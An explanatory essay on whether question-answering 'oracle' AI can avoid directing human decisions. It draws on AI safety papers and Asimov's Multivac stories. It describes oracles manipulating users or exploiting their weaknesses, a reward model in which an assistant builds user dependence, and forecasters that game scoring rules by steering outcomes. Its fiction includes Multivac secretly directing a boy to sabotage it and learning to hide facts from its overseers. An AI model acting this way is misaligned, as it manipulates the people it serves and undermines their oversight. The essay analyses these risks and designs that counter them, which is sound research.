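# Oracle versus nanny: can an AI that only answers questions be kept from directing human decisions? Asimov's Multivac and real systems

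## What separates an oracle from a nanny

In AI safety research, an oracle is an artificial intelligence that only answers questions. The name recalls Delphi, where people in ancient Greece brought questions to the temple and then chose whether to act on the replies. Researchers took up the idea because it seems to offer the knowledge of a very capable machine without the danger of letting it act on its own, since a person still makes the decisions. The opposite is a nanny, an AI that steers people for their own good whether or not they asked. An adviser whom everybody obeys is effectively governing them, so a system can move from oracle to nanny without any change in its software. Isaac Asimov depicted this shift in his stories about Multivac, a computer that answers questions and ends up managing humanity.

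An oracle speaks only when asked, answers the question without trying to push the asker one way or another, and leaves people to choose what to do and carry it out themselves. Computer algebra systems, which solve integrals and equations symbolically, come close to the pure case. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats them as primitive oracles for mathematics. A nanny speaks without being asked, shapes what it says or leaves out so that people will do what is good for them, and makes their choices or acts on their behalf. It can direct people through speech alone if they listen to it.

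Most real assistants fall somewhere between an oracle and a nanny, and attempts to grade them show that respect for a user's choices can itself turn into nannying. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives, deducts eight points when an assistant makes an important decision for the user or pushes hard for one option, four for steering by biased framing, and two for failing to say that the decision is the user's. These deductions closely match the third condition. Under the heading of encouraging learning, however, the same tests deduct seven points for giving a final answer or complete solution. An oracle would give it, and withholding it because the struggle is good for the student is nannying, unless the student asked for teaching rather than an answer.

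The standard classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range objectives. The fourth class, the tool, is not designed to pursue goals. In practice, it computes a result and displays it for a person to use, as a route planner does. Researchers dispute whether very powerful AI could remain a tool.

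The classes overlap. Engineers could build an oracle as a tool, or as an agent (an AI that takes steps in the world towards a goal) whose only permitted step is to answer. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a kind of genie, which is reasonable if answering a question counts as carrying out a task. Bostrom thought that each class could more or less emulate the others. The classes therefore differ less in what the machine could do than in what people let it do and what they keep for themselves. A nanny can belong to more than one class. It could be a sovereign, or a genie whose government orders it to keep citizens healthy.

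### Why an oracle looked safer

In the mailing-list post *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) argued that it seems easier to specify a safe goal for a machine that answers questions than for one told to remake the world according to humanity's wishes. His example goal was to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask the machine for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on how to build more ambitious machines safely.

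*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines at length an oracle that acts only by answering questions, so it can influence the world only through its user. If its goals are slightly wrong, somebody still has to read, believe and act on its answer before the mistake takes effect, whereas an agent would carry out the mistake itself. The attraction, as Sarma and Hay explain it, is that researchers might manage for a while without solving the value alignment problem (how to give a machine the right goals), and might even use the oracle to work on it.

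Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their 2012 paper that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. The user is the weak point, because an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", they wrote. Even a well-intentioned user could be tempted, since the offer could be a world without poverty, war or disease. The oracle could also find each person's weaknesses and play rival institutions against one another. Sarma and Hay list precautions from this literature, including physical containment, restricting the output to yes or no, running the machine inside a simulated world where people can watch it, and resetting it after every question so that it cannot conduct a long campaign of persuasion.

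Other dangers do not require the AI to scheme. Bostrom conceded in 2005 that people who could question an oracle would hold great power, and that someone would have to limit the right to ask. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering, had made a point that is perhaps harder to answer. He wrote that if you ask an oracle for a plan of action, you let it reshape reality with you as its intermediary. A plan is a valid answer to a question, so an AI that only answers questions can still act through a person who carries out a plan they could not have written and cannot fully check.

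### Four routes of drift

Drift is any gradual change that turns a system people consult into one that directs what they do. It can happen because the system chooses answers for their effects, its owners give it the means to act, users stop deciding for themselves, or institutions attach consequences to its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers. They count present-day news aggregators that feed readers stories confirming their views as very weak manipulative oracles. A system can become manipulative without anyone programming it to. If its reward depends on what readers do next, training will favour whatever influences them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more generally in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering hard questions well already takes powerful optimisation,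 a search that hits a tiny target among countless possible outputs, so any oracle that can do it must have something like a goal.

Grace's notes for the following week, *Superintelligence 16*, contain a partial reply. A program can search for the plan that would produce the most paperclips if you followed it, or for the sentence that would produce the most paperclips if you heard it. Both searches are powerful, but only the second rewards persuasion, since a plan that scores well may still sound so bad that you refuse it. This is a good distinction, and designers have tried to build it into an oracle's reward, partly to prevent predictions that come true only because people heard them. However, the asker could still follow a plan with a flaw that nobody notices.

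In share trading, owners can turn an adviser into an actor without changing its analysis. At first, a program ranks possible trades and a broker places the orders. The firm then connects the program to the exchange so that it can place orders itself. Its analysis may be identical before and after. According to Grace's notes, the pressure to make this change arises because keeping a person in every decision costs money if people are slow and scarce compared with machines. She adds in earlier notes that the cost depends on how often the machine has to stop. A daily check costs little, but requiring approval for every step could leave a supervised system unable to compete with an unsupervised one.

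Driving directions show the change in the asker. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes someone who asks an assistant for a route, finds it usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the drive alone. The driver's goals never changed. Oberman turns the habit into a number, ε, the share of a person's behaviour that currently follows the advice, and lets it move with use:

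ε(next round) = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades without reinforcement. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ), so the person ends up following the advice half the time if reliance forms and fades at the same rate, and always if it never fades. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It omits the driver who infers from a suggested turn that there must be traffic ahead and picks some other road, which is how an oracle's designers intended people to use it.

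Chat logs suggest that people increasingly ask chatbots to make judgements for them. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" for an authority to which people hand over their judgement, nearly the reverse of its meaning in the safety literature. The paper separates requests such as "What should my fitness goals be?" from requests for ways of working those goals out. In 140,834 messages that 52 people donated, dating from December 2022 to August 2026, the share of requests that handed over a judgement, a decision or the substance of a text rose steadily. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they gave the chatbot most often. The participants were volunteers who already took personal questions to chatbots, and the logs show what they asked for, not whether they followed the answers. Still, a machine that answers the fitness question has answered only what the user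 asked, since the user's own wording handed over the judgement.

Following a better-informed adviser can be reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines when it is rational to defer to systems that outperform human experts. It develops a "total evidence" account, in which a person weighs the system's answer along with everything else they know. The rival view, preemptionism, holds that the answer replaces the person's own reasons. A patient who weighs the answer might take the same pill as one who defers in the strict sense, which means taking the answer as the decision without weighing it. But only the first patient can notice that the system was never told about an allergy.

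Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose algorithm recommends which mortgage applications to approve. Their concern is racial discrimination, since the approval rate for black applicants falls even though the bank has hidden applicants' race from the algorithm. The example also shows how an oracle can drift into directing people's lives when an institution uses it. Officially the algorithm only recommends, but if the loan officers approve everyone it recommends and nobody else, its output is the decision. The applicants whose lives it directs never asked it anything, and only the bank is free to ignore its advice.

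Only one of these changes, choosing answers for their effects, is a fault in the machine. The trading program, the route planner and the mortgage algorithm could each work as designed and be more accurate than the people they serve. Accuracy speeds up the change, because people are more willing to connect a good forecaster to the exchange and to stop checking a map that is usually right. So an engineer could build an oracle with no incentive to influence anybody, and its owners, its users and the institutions around it could still let it make the decisions.

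### The person between answer and action

The stakes are highest with machines more capable than any human. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, the power to act on the world in pursuit of goals. Nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour, the paper argues, and even innocuous goals can give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather power. It therefore proposes a system that explains and predicts but does not act. An oracle fits this reasoning only while people remain a real check on it, because they might then reject a bad answer before anyone acts on it. If people always follow its answers, the oracle can affect the world as much as an agent could, and its builders may have skipped the safety work that an agent would have required.

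Some researchers doubt that the distinction is firm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent that acts through text, with less control over events than other agents have. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is more hopeful about controllable tools but does not call them inherently safe. He contrasts a chainsaw, which is not inherently dangerous, with a pet tiger.

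A user's freedom to refuse an AI's advice is not enough to keep the AI in check. Oberman observes that "free to ignore it" describes a single exchange, whereas safety has to last through a whole relationship, and he works out an example in which it does not. A system is rewarded with its user's approval each round, and a user who already relies on it approves more readily. A message that builds dependence is less useful than a plain answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points at once, but it adds 0.01 points to every later round, with each further round counting 5 per cent less than the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the later gains from opening with such a message total about 0.097, less than the initial loss, so the system does best by answering plainly. In sixteen rounds they total about 0.102, so it does best by building dependence. The system and the reward are the same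 in both cases, so testing single messages before launch would not reveal the difference.

Requiring a person's approval does not settle whether an AI is an oracle or a nanny. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they had the final say. If the adviser is superhuman, the person approving its plan may be unable to judge it at all. Grace considers a genie that describes what it will do and waits for consent. If the genie has subtly misunderstood human values, its summary would have to draw attention to the detail it misjudged for the person to catch the mistake, in a short conversation about a large and complicated future.

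*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a way to test how useful such a check is. A player gets advice from a stronger program that may be working against them. The chance that the program is hostile is high enough that a player who always followed its advice would do worse than one who always ignored it. The advice therefore helps only if the player can tell, move by move, when to trust it. The paper argues that if players did best by ignoring the advice altogether, that would be bad news for anyone hoping to handle a superhuman oracle.

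## Multivac: a machine that answers questions and ends up giving orders

Asimov published more than a dozen stories about Multivac between 1955 and 1983. He modeled the name on UNIVAC, an early mainframe whose name he mistakenly took to mean a machine with one vacuum tube. Multivac is usually an enormous government computer that answers questions in ordinary language, but almost everything else about it varies. It is half a mile long in one story, fills Washington, D.C., in another and has no particular location in a third. It only calculates in some stories and has moods in others. In "Key Item" (1968), it refuses to answer until somebody says please. Asimov never reconciled these versions, so the stories are best read as separate thought experiments about machines that share a name.

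The description of Multivac as both an "oracle" and a "nanny" circulates online with a citation to Aaron Jaffe's *Spoiler Alert* (2019), a work of literary criticism. Jaffe's chapter on Multivac, *There Is Yet Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, supports only the first label. It describes a machine that collects massive amounts of information about the past, adds "oracle-like analysis" and predicts the future. Jaffe distinguishes Multivac from the humanoid robot and from the "glorified space nanny", a computer that is identified with a spaceship, steers it and keeps the passengers alive.

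His contrast concerns only the form of the machine, since Multivac has neither a ship nor a body. In two of the stories, Multivac looks after people more thoroughly than any ship's computer does, so "nanny" suits those stories even though Jaffe's chapter uses the word for something else. Jaffe treats Multivac as a forerunner of the search engine. He is not writing about AI safety, and he says that he does not find the term "artificial intelligence" helpful here. He compares Multivac with Google, which ranks pages by their links, and with WolframAlpha, which computes answers from data that experts have checked. WolframAlpha's programmers had evidently read Asimov, because when Jaffe asked it how to reverse the decay of the universe, it replied with Multivac's line about insufficient data.

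Asimov thought an invented machine was useful for this kind of question. In his introduction to *The Life and Times of Multivac* (1975, reprinted 1976), he wrote that people who argue about man versus machine from the standpoint of today get lost in emotions and side issues, and that the problem becomes simple if you move it several centuries ahead, to a world with few people and an immensely powerful machine. But Asimov also decides how accurate Multivac is, how obedient the police are and how everything ends, so his plots are no evidence of how likely a real system is to go the same way. They can show that a sequence of events makes sense, and that each person in it could have had a decent reason for what they did.

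### When the answer counts as the decision

In "Franchise" (1955), Multivac replaces the American election with an interview. It picks the most representative voter in the country, a department-store clerk from Indiana, and asks him questions, including one about the price of eggs. From his replies and its other data, it works out whom the electorate would have chosen, and those candidates take office. The clerk is proud of having done his civic duty, although he never chose a candidate. Asimov was extrapolating from UNIVAC, which had forecast an election result from a small sample of votes. Nobody else votes in Multivac's election, so its forecast, unlike an ordinary one, can't be checked against the full count. Multivac still only answers a question about how people would vote. The law makes its answer binding, as the loan officers' habit of approval did with the mortgage algorithm.

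In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), people only appear to obey Multivac. Earth has defeated an alien enemy, and the public credits the machine with the strategy. Three of the men who ran the war then confess to one another that they hadn't trusted it. The chief programmer distrusted the incoming data and altered it. The man who interpreted the output distrusted the machine and adjusted its results by instinct. The director distrusted the reports he received and made the hard decisions by tossing a coin. An oracle should leave its users free to refuse, and all three men used that freedom, but they did so in secret, so nobody could question their choices. The story is slight and ends with a joke, but it illustrates a problem with measuring a machine's influence from the outside, since official reliance on a system does not prove that its answers determine any decisions.

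### A forecast that causes the crime

An answer can also change the thing it describes. In "Jokester" (1956), one of the few people with a talent for questioning Multivac asks it where jokes come from. It answers that an extraterrestrial intelligence planted them in human minds to study human psychology. Asked what will happen once people know this, Multivac replies that the experiment will end, because it works only on subjects who are unaware of it. The men in the room then find that nothing is funny any more. Multivac answered correctly and did not try to influence anyone, but hearing the answer was enough to make humour disappear.

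Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) applies the same idea to crime. Multivac has been growing for fifty years and holds a file on each of four billion people. Every day it projects their lives one day ahead and lists the crimes they are likely to commit, with a probability for each. Local Correction Departments receive the forecasts for their areas and send officers to prevent the crimes. The Central Board of Corrections in Washington gets the whole list, a stack of paper about six inches thick. Its chairman, Bernard Gulliman, glances through it for murders but isn't expected to read the rest, which is too long for any human to read.

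Prevention had once been gentle. One character, Elizabeth Manners, remembers from her childhood a bank employee who was thinking of stealing fifty thousand dollars. The authorities telephoned him and told him to leave the money alone, and he did. As people came to believe that nobody could outsmart Multivac, fewer of them intended to commit crimes, and officials used the machine's growing capacity to add lesser offences to the list, including wife-beating five years before the story begins. Gulliman estimates that a day's list contains at least two thousand cases and that perhaps 30 per cent of them will happen anyway. He then has Multivac analyse whether it could forecast disease as well, and it reports favourably. Gulliman himself pushes for this expansion. He hopes to be the first chairman with no murders in his term and expects the voters to reward him.

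The public can also use Multivac as an oracle. At eighteen, everyone must tell Multivac their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds. In return, anybody can walk into a local station, type a question in a booth and get an answer within minutes. Up to five million circuits may be answering questions at any moment. Asimov writes that the answers are not always certain but are the best available, and that everyone who asks knows this and has faith in them. The booths are close to a pure oracle, since people visit them by choice and ask what they like. But Multivac records every question as another fact about the person who asked it, and uses these facts in its forecasts. Companies that run real chatbots store similarly private conversations, and must decide when to refer a user to the police.

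One morning the forecast includes a crime so grave that the coordinator, Ali Othman, and his assistant leave it off the list they give Gulliman. Multivac names Joseph Manners, Elizabeth's mild-mannered husband, and puts the probability at 12.3 per cent. For almost any other offence they would wait to see whether the figure rose. Instead they have Manners watched, then confined to his house, then arrested, although he protests that the law forbids arresting someone for a crime he has only planned. The probability changes as follows.

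| What the officials have done | Probability of the crime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12.3% |
| Put Joseph Manners under observation, then house arrest | 17.3% |
| Arrested him | 22.4% |
| Ordered a search for his younger son, Ben | 19.6% |
| Found Multivac's instructions to Ben and ordered his capture | under 4% |

Othman cannot understand the rise. He suspects accomplices, but Multivac has identified none, and arresting one conspirator ought to scare off the others. A "Psychic Probe" of Manners finds no sign of a crime. The forecast is actually about sixteen-year-old Ben, but it appears under his father's name because nobody under eighteen has a separate file. The officers around the house had no orders about the rest of the family, and one of them glanced at Ben's papers and let him go.

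At the Baltimore station, Ben asks Multivac whether there is any way to help his father. Multivac prints a long card directing him to take the expressway to Washington, tell a guard that he is a courier for a Dr. Trumbull, pass through a series of doors and push down a small lever when a spot lights up red. Ben cannot see what this has to do with his question, but he trusts Multivac completely and leaves at a run. Pushing the lever would burn out so many circuits that repairs would take a month, and Gulliman believes that losing Multivac even briefly would bring down the government and the economy. The crime worse than murder is the destruction of Multivac, which Multivac itself planned. It chose the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages.

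Officers arrested Ben's father because of the forecast, and Ben would not have gone to the booth without that arrest. The forecast is close to a self-fulfilling prediction, one that comes true because people act on it, although here officers catch Ben before he reaches the lever. The officials make things worse by taking each rise in the probability as a sign that they have not been severe enough, when the rise partly reflects their own severity. If they had waited at 12.3 per cent, as they would have for a fraud, Ben might have stayed at home. A forecast given to people who can intervene has to include a guess about what they will do, so Multivac could not give a probability for this crime that was independent of their reaction.

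Multivac does all this with words. It has other powers, since Asimov writes that it directs Earth's economy, and it also decides which member of the Manners family gets a ticket to the ceremony where Ben's older brother becomes an adult. But in the plot against itself it only reports and answers questions, while officers make the arrests and Ben does the travelling. Michael Wilson warns that someone who asks an oracle for a plan becomes its intermediary, which is exactly Ben's position. The forecast that sets off these events is accurate, and it misleads only because Multivac, within the filing rules, does not say which member of the family it means. Multivac seems unable to falsify its own reports, but it can instruct Ben to lie to a guard. Othman points out that Multivac also answered Ben's question correctly, since his father does go free.

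Two of Multivac's routine duties reveal its plan. It must report the probability of its own destruction, so the officials see the figure rise when they take the wrong steps and fall once they look for Ben. It must also record every answer it gives. Officers trace Ben to the station an hour after he has left and find the whole plan in the files. Othman calls Multivac an amateur at concealment and expects it to improve by learning to hide some facts and leave others unrecorded. Any instruction could then contain a trap, and nobody would be able to tell. So far, though, the people conceal more than the machine does, since Multivac reported the threat on the first day and Othman kept it from his chairman until Ben was on his way to the lever.

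At the end, Othman types a question nobody has asked before: what does Multivac itself want more than anything else? It replies, "I want to die." Othman concludes that people have loaded all their troubles onto something that has become a living thing, and that it is tired. Asimov said he took this ending from an old tale about a sibyl, a prophetess of the ancient world. In Petronius's *Satyricon*, boys ask the Sibyl of Cumae what she wants, and she gives the same answer.

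Multivac's tiredness is the part of the story that transfers least to real systems, but a machine with any other private aim could have used the same forecast, arrest and card. The aim does affect whether Multivac is acting as a nanny or a manipulator. It is a nanny working through the state when it has officers stop a man from beating his wife, but it manipulates Ben when it sends him to the lever for a purpose of its own. Ben is useful to it only because years of good advice have taught everyone to do what the card says.

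### A machine that no longer needs people to act

In "The Last Question" (1956), people ask Multivac and its successors over ten trillion years whether anything can reverse entropy, the running down of the universe. Jaffe counts six occasions on which the reply is that there is not yet enough data for a meaningful answer. An oracle should behave this way, admitting ignorance and waiting for someone to ask again. By the time the last machine works out the answer, the stars are dead and there is nobody left to tell, so it demonstrates the answer with the words "Let there be light". The result is presumably welcome, but no person has heard the answer and decided what to do with it. The machine moves from answering to acting without needing any purpose beyond answering the question.

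In *The Life and Times of Multivac*, the machine acts on its own even though people are still around. Asimov had already imagined machines that manage the world economy for humanity's benefit in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), but this Multivac controls far more. Catastrophes have killed almost everyone. Computers saved the survivors, directed the recovery and kept improving their own designs until they merged into one global network. Five million people now live in comfort while millions of robots do the work. Multivac still answers questions through nearly a million outlets, but this is now a minor public service. It is also the only judge in criminal trials, which have no prosecution or defence. People may choose their own way of life unless Multivac judges that the choice would reduce human happiness. Offences include having a child illegally and pursuing a life's work without permission.

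Asimov writes that this Multivac permits any kind of talk, because talk is unimportant, and prevents or punishes only acts. This puts people in nearly the position intended for an oracle AI, which may talk but not act.

The story opens with the trial of Simon Hines, who has attacked one of Multivac's outlets. Ronald Bakst, a man in his nineties who designs mathematical games, was present and testifies against him. Hines loses all his work permits for two years. Bakst's partner, Noreen, leaves him over it, then returns as a messenger from the Congress, a group of fourteen self-appointed opponents of Multivac to which Bakst once belonged. The argument that follows covers most of what one could say for and against such a machine.

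Bakst reminds Noreen of the twentieth century, says that people now live long, secure and happy lives, and asks whether she wants to go back. The trial partly supports him, since human courts would have convicted Hines faster and less fairly, and punished him more crudely. Noreen does not want the old world back and grants that Multivac's help brought humanity through. But she thinks people no longer need that help, and that more of it will "soften us to death". She says people would direct the farms, mines and factories themselves without Multivac. When Bakst asks how well, she replies that they would do it well enough, and better with practice. He points out that everyone has work of their own choosing. She answers that they can choose anything as long as it is unimportant, and that Multivac can take even that away, as Hines has just found out.

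Noreen and Bakst disagree about whether people should accept worse management in exchange for managing things themselves, and about how much worse it would be. Neither claims that Multivac is bad at its job. Noreen's position is hard to test because nobody can get the practice she is counting on while Multivac does the work. The weakness in Bakst's position is that he defends Multivac by how happy people are, and a machine could also meet that standard by changing the people.

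Bakst knows this and uses it to defeat Multivac. He has been working to destroy it since he left the Congress. His mathematical games include a proof that any network like Multivac's, however complicated, must have at least one point where interference will set off a chain of overloads that brings down the whole network. Multivac guards that point with electronics and robots, so Bakst has to win its trust, partly by testifying against Hines, and then distract it.

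Bakst distracts Multivac by asking for help with a problem about combinations of genes. Multivac objects that a complete list of the combinations could never be finished in the lifetime of the universe. Bakst replies that some combinations are more probable than others, which would shorten the task enormously. It would still take a great deal of time, and Multivac asks how it could justify that to itself. Bakst answers that the research could lead to a more contented humanity. Multivac's ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and Bakst explains that, by those ethics, nothing could increase happiness more than accepting Multivac. So Multivac cuts the effort it spends on running the world to a minimum and gives the rest to the problem.

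This is a more disturbing picture of where nannying can lead than the courts and the work permits. A nanny whose success depends on contented people can take better care of them or arrange for people who are easier to satisfy, and nothing in Multivac's ethics rules out the second method. Noreen sees at once that Multivac will turn its attention back to governing if it gives up on the problem, and that nobody will ever want to be free of it again if it succeeds. Bakst truthfully calls his proposal only a suggestion, but he poses the question to influence Multivac, much as Multivac used an answer to influence a boy in the 1958 story.

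Bakst goes to the Multivac centre in Denver, with the fourteen members of the Congress present as projected images, and pulls a joint apart. The machine's constant whisper stops and no robots come for him. He announces that Multivac has burned out, that nobody can rebuild it and that he has given them their freedom. When nobody answers, he reminds them that they have talked about freedom, then asks, less certainly, whether it isn't what they want.

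Asimov ends the story with the members' silence, which may mean that they are frightened or that they are only now considering whether they meant what they said. While Multivac ruled, they could demand its removal without planning for what would follow. Bakst has also made an irreversible decision for five million people without asking them, which is what the members had accused Multivac of doing. The robots are still working, and people will now have to find out whether Noreen was right that humans could run them.

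## Designs that remove an oracle's reason to influence its readers

Multivac planned its own destruction because it wanted to die, but a real forecasting system could steer events without wanting anything. If its training rewards accurate forecasts and people act on them, it can score well either by working out what will happen or by giving an answer that makes events easier to predict. Researchers have tried to solve this by changing what an oracle can gain from its readers, what it can tell them, or how much choice it has over the answer.

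### Forecasts that change what they predict

If depositors hear a prediction that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Self-fulfilling predictions like this one are a case of performative prediction, in which announcing a prediction changes how likely the event is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers predictions that make themselves false. A forecast of heavy traffic can turn out wrong because it sends drivers onto other roads.

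*Price as Focal Point* (2026) traces the process in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public estimate of the odds. A rise in the price of a candidate's victory can improve the candidate's chances, because people take it as a sign that informed bettors know something, and donors and journalists shift their attention. The rise can also hurt the candidate if supporters think victory is certain and stay at home, or if it alarms the other side into voting. So nobody can tell which way a forecast will push events without knowing how its readers will react.

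People may even react to a prediction they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. There was no real predictor, and the contents did not change after the supposed prediction, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 42 to 45 per cent of participants in one study took only Box B, compared with 15.3 per cent when a random device had filled it.

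In the last of these studies, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. The supposed AI made the same prediction for each person every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. The improvement came from the group for whom it always predicted "both boxes". Box B was always empty for them, so they may have learned to take both boxes to collect the dollar. This explanation doesn't require them to have believed the AI could foresee their choices, but the prediction still fulfilled itself, because it was the reason box B was empty.

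### Why a reward for accuracy can be a reward for steering

Imagine that a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance that a local bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 50 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 98 per cent. The developers score the AI by squared error. They count a failure as 1 and survival as 0, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the outcome and the announced probability q. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

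p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the true one, p. The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. A weather forecaster can't change that uncertainty, so she does best by announcing q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. But in the bank example, the announcement also changes p.

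| Announced chance of failure | True chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1100 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.1640 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 and 98 per cent, are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people read them. The expected penalty for a self-consistent forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for 5 per cent and 0.0196 for 98 per cent. So the oracle minimises its expected penalty by forecasting a 98 per cent chance of a run, and an auditor who compared its forecasts with what happened would find them excellent.

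The score rewards certainty rather than disaster as such, and it is a matter of luck whether the more certain outcome is also the one people want. If a run destroyed the bank only 90 per cent of the time, the penalty for announcing it would be 0.09, and the oracle would score best by keeping everyone calm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the self-consistent forecast with the best score is always at one of the extremes, never between others.

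They also showed that the best-scoring forecast is usually not quite honest. In their own bank example, announcing a probability p makes the true probability of a run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. But an oracle penalised by squared error does better than with any of these if it announces that a run is certain. This raises the true probability to 94.6 per cent and gives an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 90 per cent. A slight exaggeration adds only a small number squared to the expected penalty, while the extra withdrawals it causes make the outcome noticeably more certain. The oracle in the newspaper example has no reason to exaggerate, because its readers react only to whether the forecast reaches 50 per cent.

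A better score can solve only part of this. For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scores that keep exaggeration as small as you like, provided there is a limit on how strongly readers react. These scores must make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others, which would make them awkward to train with. For three or more outcomes, they proved that no proper scoring rule can limit exaggeration in this way. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. But a score that only enforces honesty would not save the newspaper's bank, because 98 per cent is an honest forecast in that case.

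Whether a system learns to exploit any of this depends on how its developers train it. If they use only historical records, the outcomes were settled before the system answered, so it could not have improved its score by changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when a learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in the training process can reveal it. If the newspaper bought a harmless forecaster and then began updating it every month on whether its published forecasts came true, it could unintentionally give the forecaster a reason to influence readers.

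Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training procedures that avoid this by treating the latest outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast. In the newspaper example, if the system first announces a 30 per cent risk, the true risk is 5 per cent, so the system moves its forecast to 5 and stays there. If it starts at 60, it moves to 98 and stays there. The process doesn't favour a run, which is an improvement, but whether the bank survives depends on an arbitrary first guess.

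### The counterfactual oracle

A causal influence diagram can show where a designer could intervene. It is a graph in which arrows stand for causes and special symbols mark a system's decisions and rewards. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) drew one for a question-answering system. An arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, which depends on what happens. An ordinary oracle has both the ability to influence the world, which requires the first arrow, and an incentive to do so, which requires the second.

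Some questions lack one of these arrows. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give the example of theorem proving, where a program can check a proof and the result does not depend on who reads it. For questions about the future, an oracle cannot permanently do without either arrow. Its answers are useless if nobody ever reads them, and it has no incentive to be right if reality never affects its reward.

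Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this by removing one arrow at a time, at random. Suppose somebody asks about a quantity F, which will be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The oracle gives an answer o. A random device then decides whether an erasure event E takes place, perhaps once in a hundred questions. If there is no erasure, the oracle's task ends immediately with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores the answer, waits to find out F, and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule S. The reward is

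R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score when one occurs. The oracle's answer doesn't change that probability, so only the score in erased cases matters. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it can't affect F. The oracle is therefore in the same position as the weather forecaster, and its best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. It must answer before it can know whether an erasure will happen, so it gives the same answer when people do read it. A persuasive or frightening answer earns the oracle no extra reward, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads what it said.

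If depositors stay as calm when no forecast is published as they do when a low one is, the counterfactual oracle gives the bank a 5 per cent chance of failing. A forecast of 98 per cent would bring it an expected penalty of about 0.91 in the erased cases. The newspaper prints 5 per cent, nobody panics, and the forecast is correct.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the forecast, and 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast if people did. The network learned only from erased cases, and its error in those cases fell to zero. But when it correctly predicted that a company would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, publishing the figure raised the profit to 7.8. The only forecast that would have stayed true after publication was 10.5. The experiment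 confirms that a network trained with this reward learns what the formula implies. It can't show how a much more capable system would behave, since a network this simple could not have manipulated anybody.

The gap between the answer and the result is most obvious when a warning prevents what it warns of. Suppose a dam has a 40 per cent chance of failing this winter if nobody does anything. Its operators will lower the water if they see a forecast of 10 per cent or more, which reduces the risk to 1 per cent. The counterfactual oracle answers 40 per cent, so the operators lower the water, and 40 per cent is no longer the actual risk. An oracle scored on what actually happens would do best by announcing 10 per cent, the lowest figure that gets the water lowered, but this would badly understate the danger the operators had faced.

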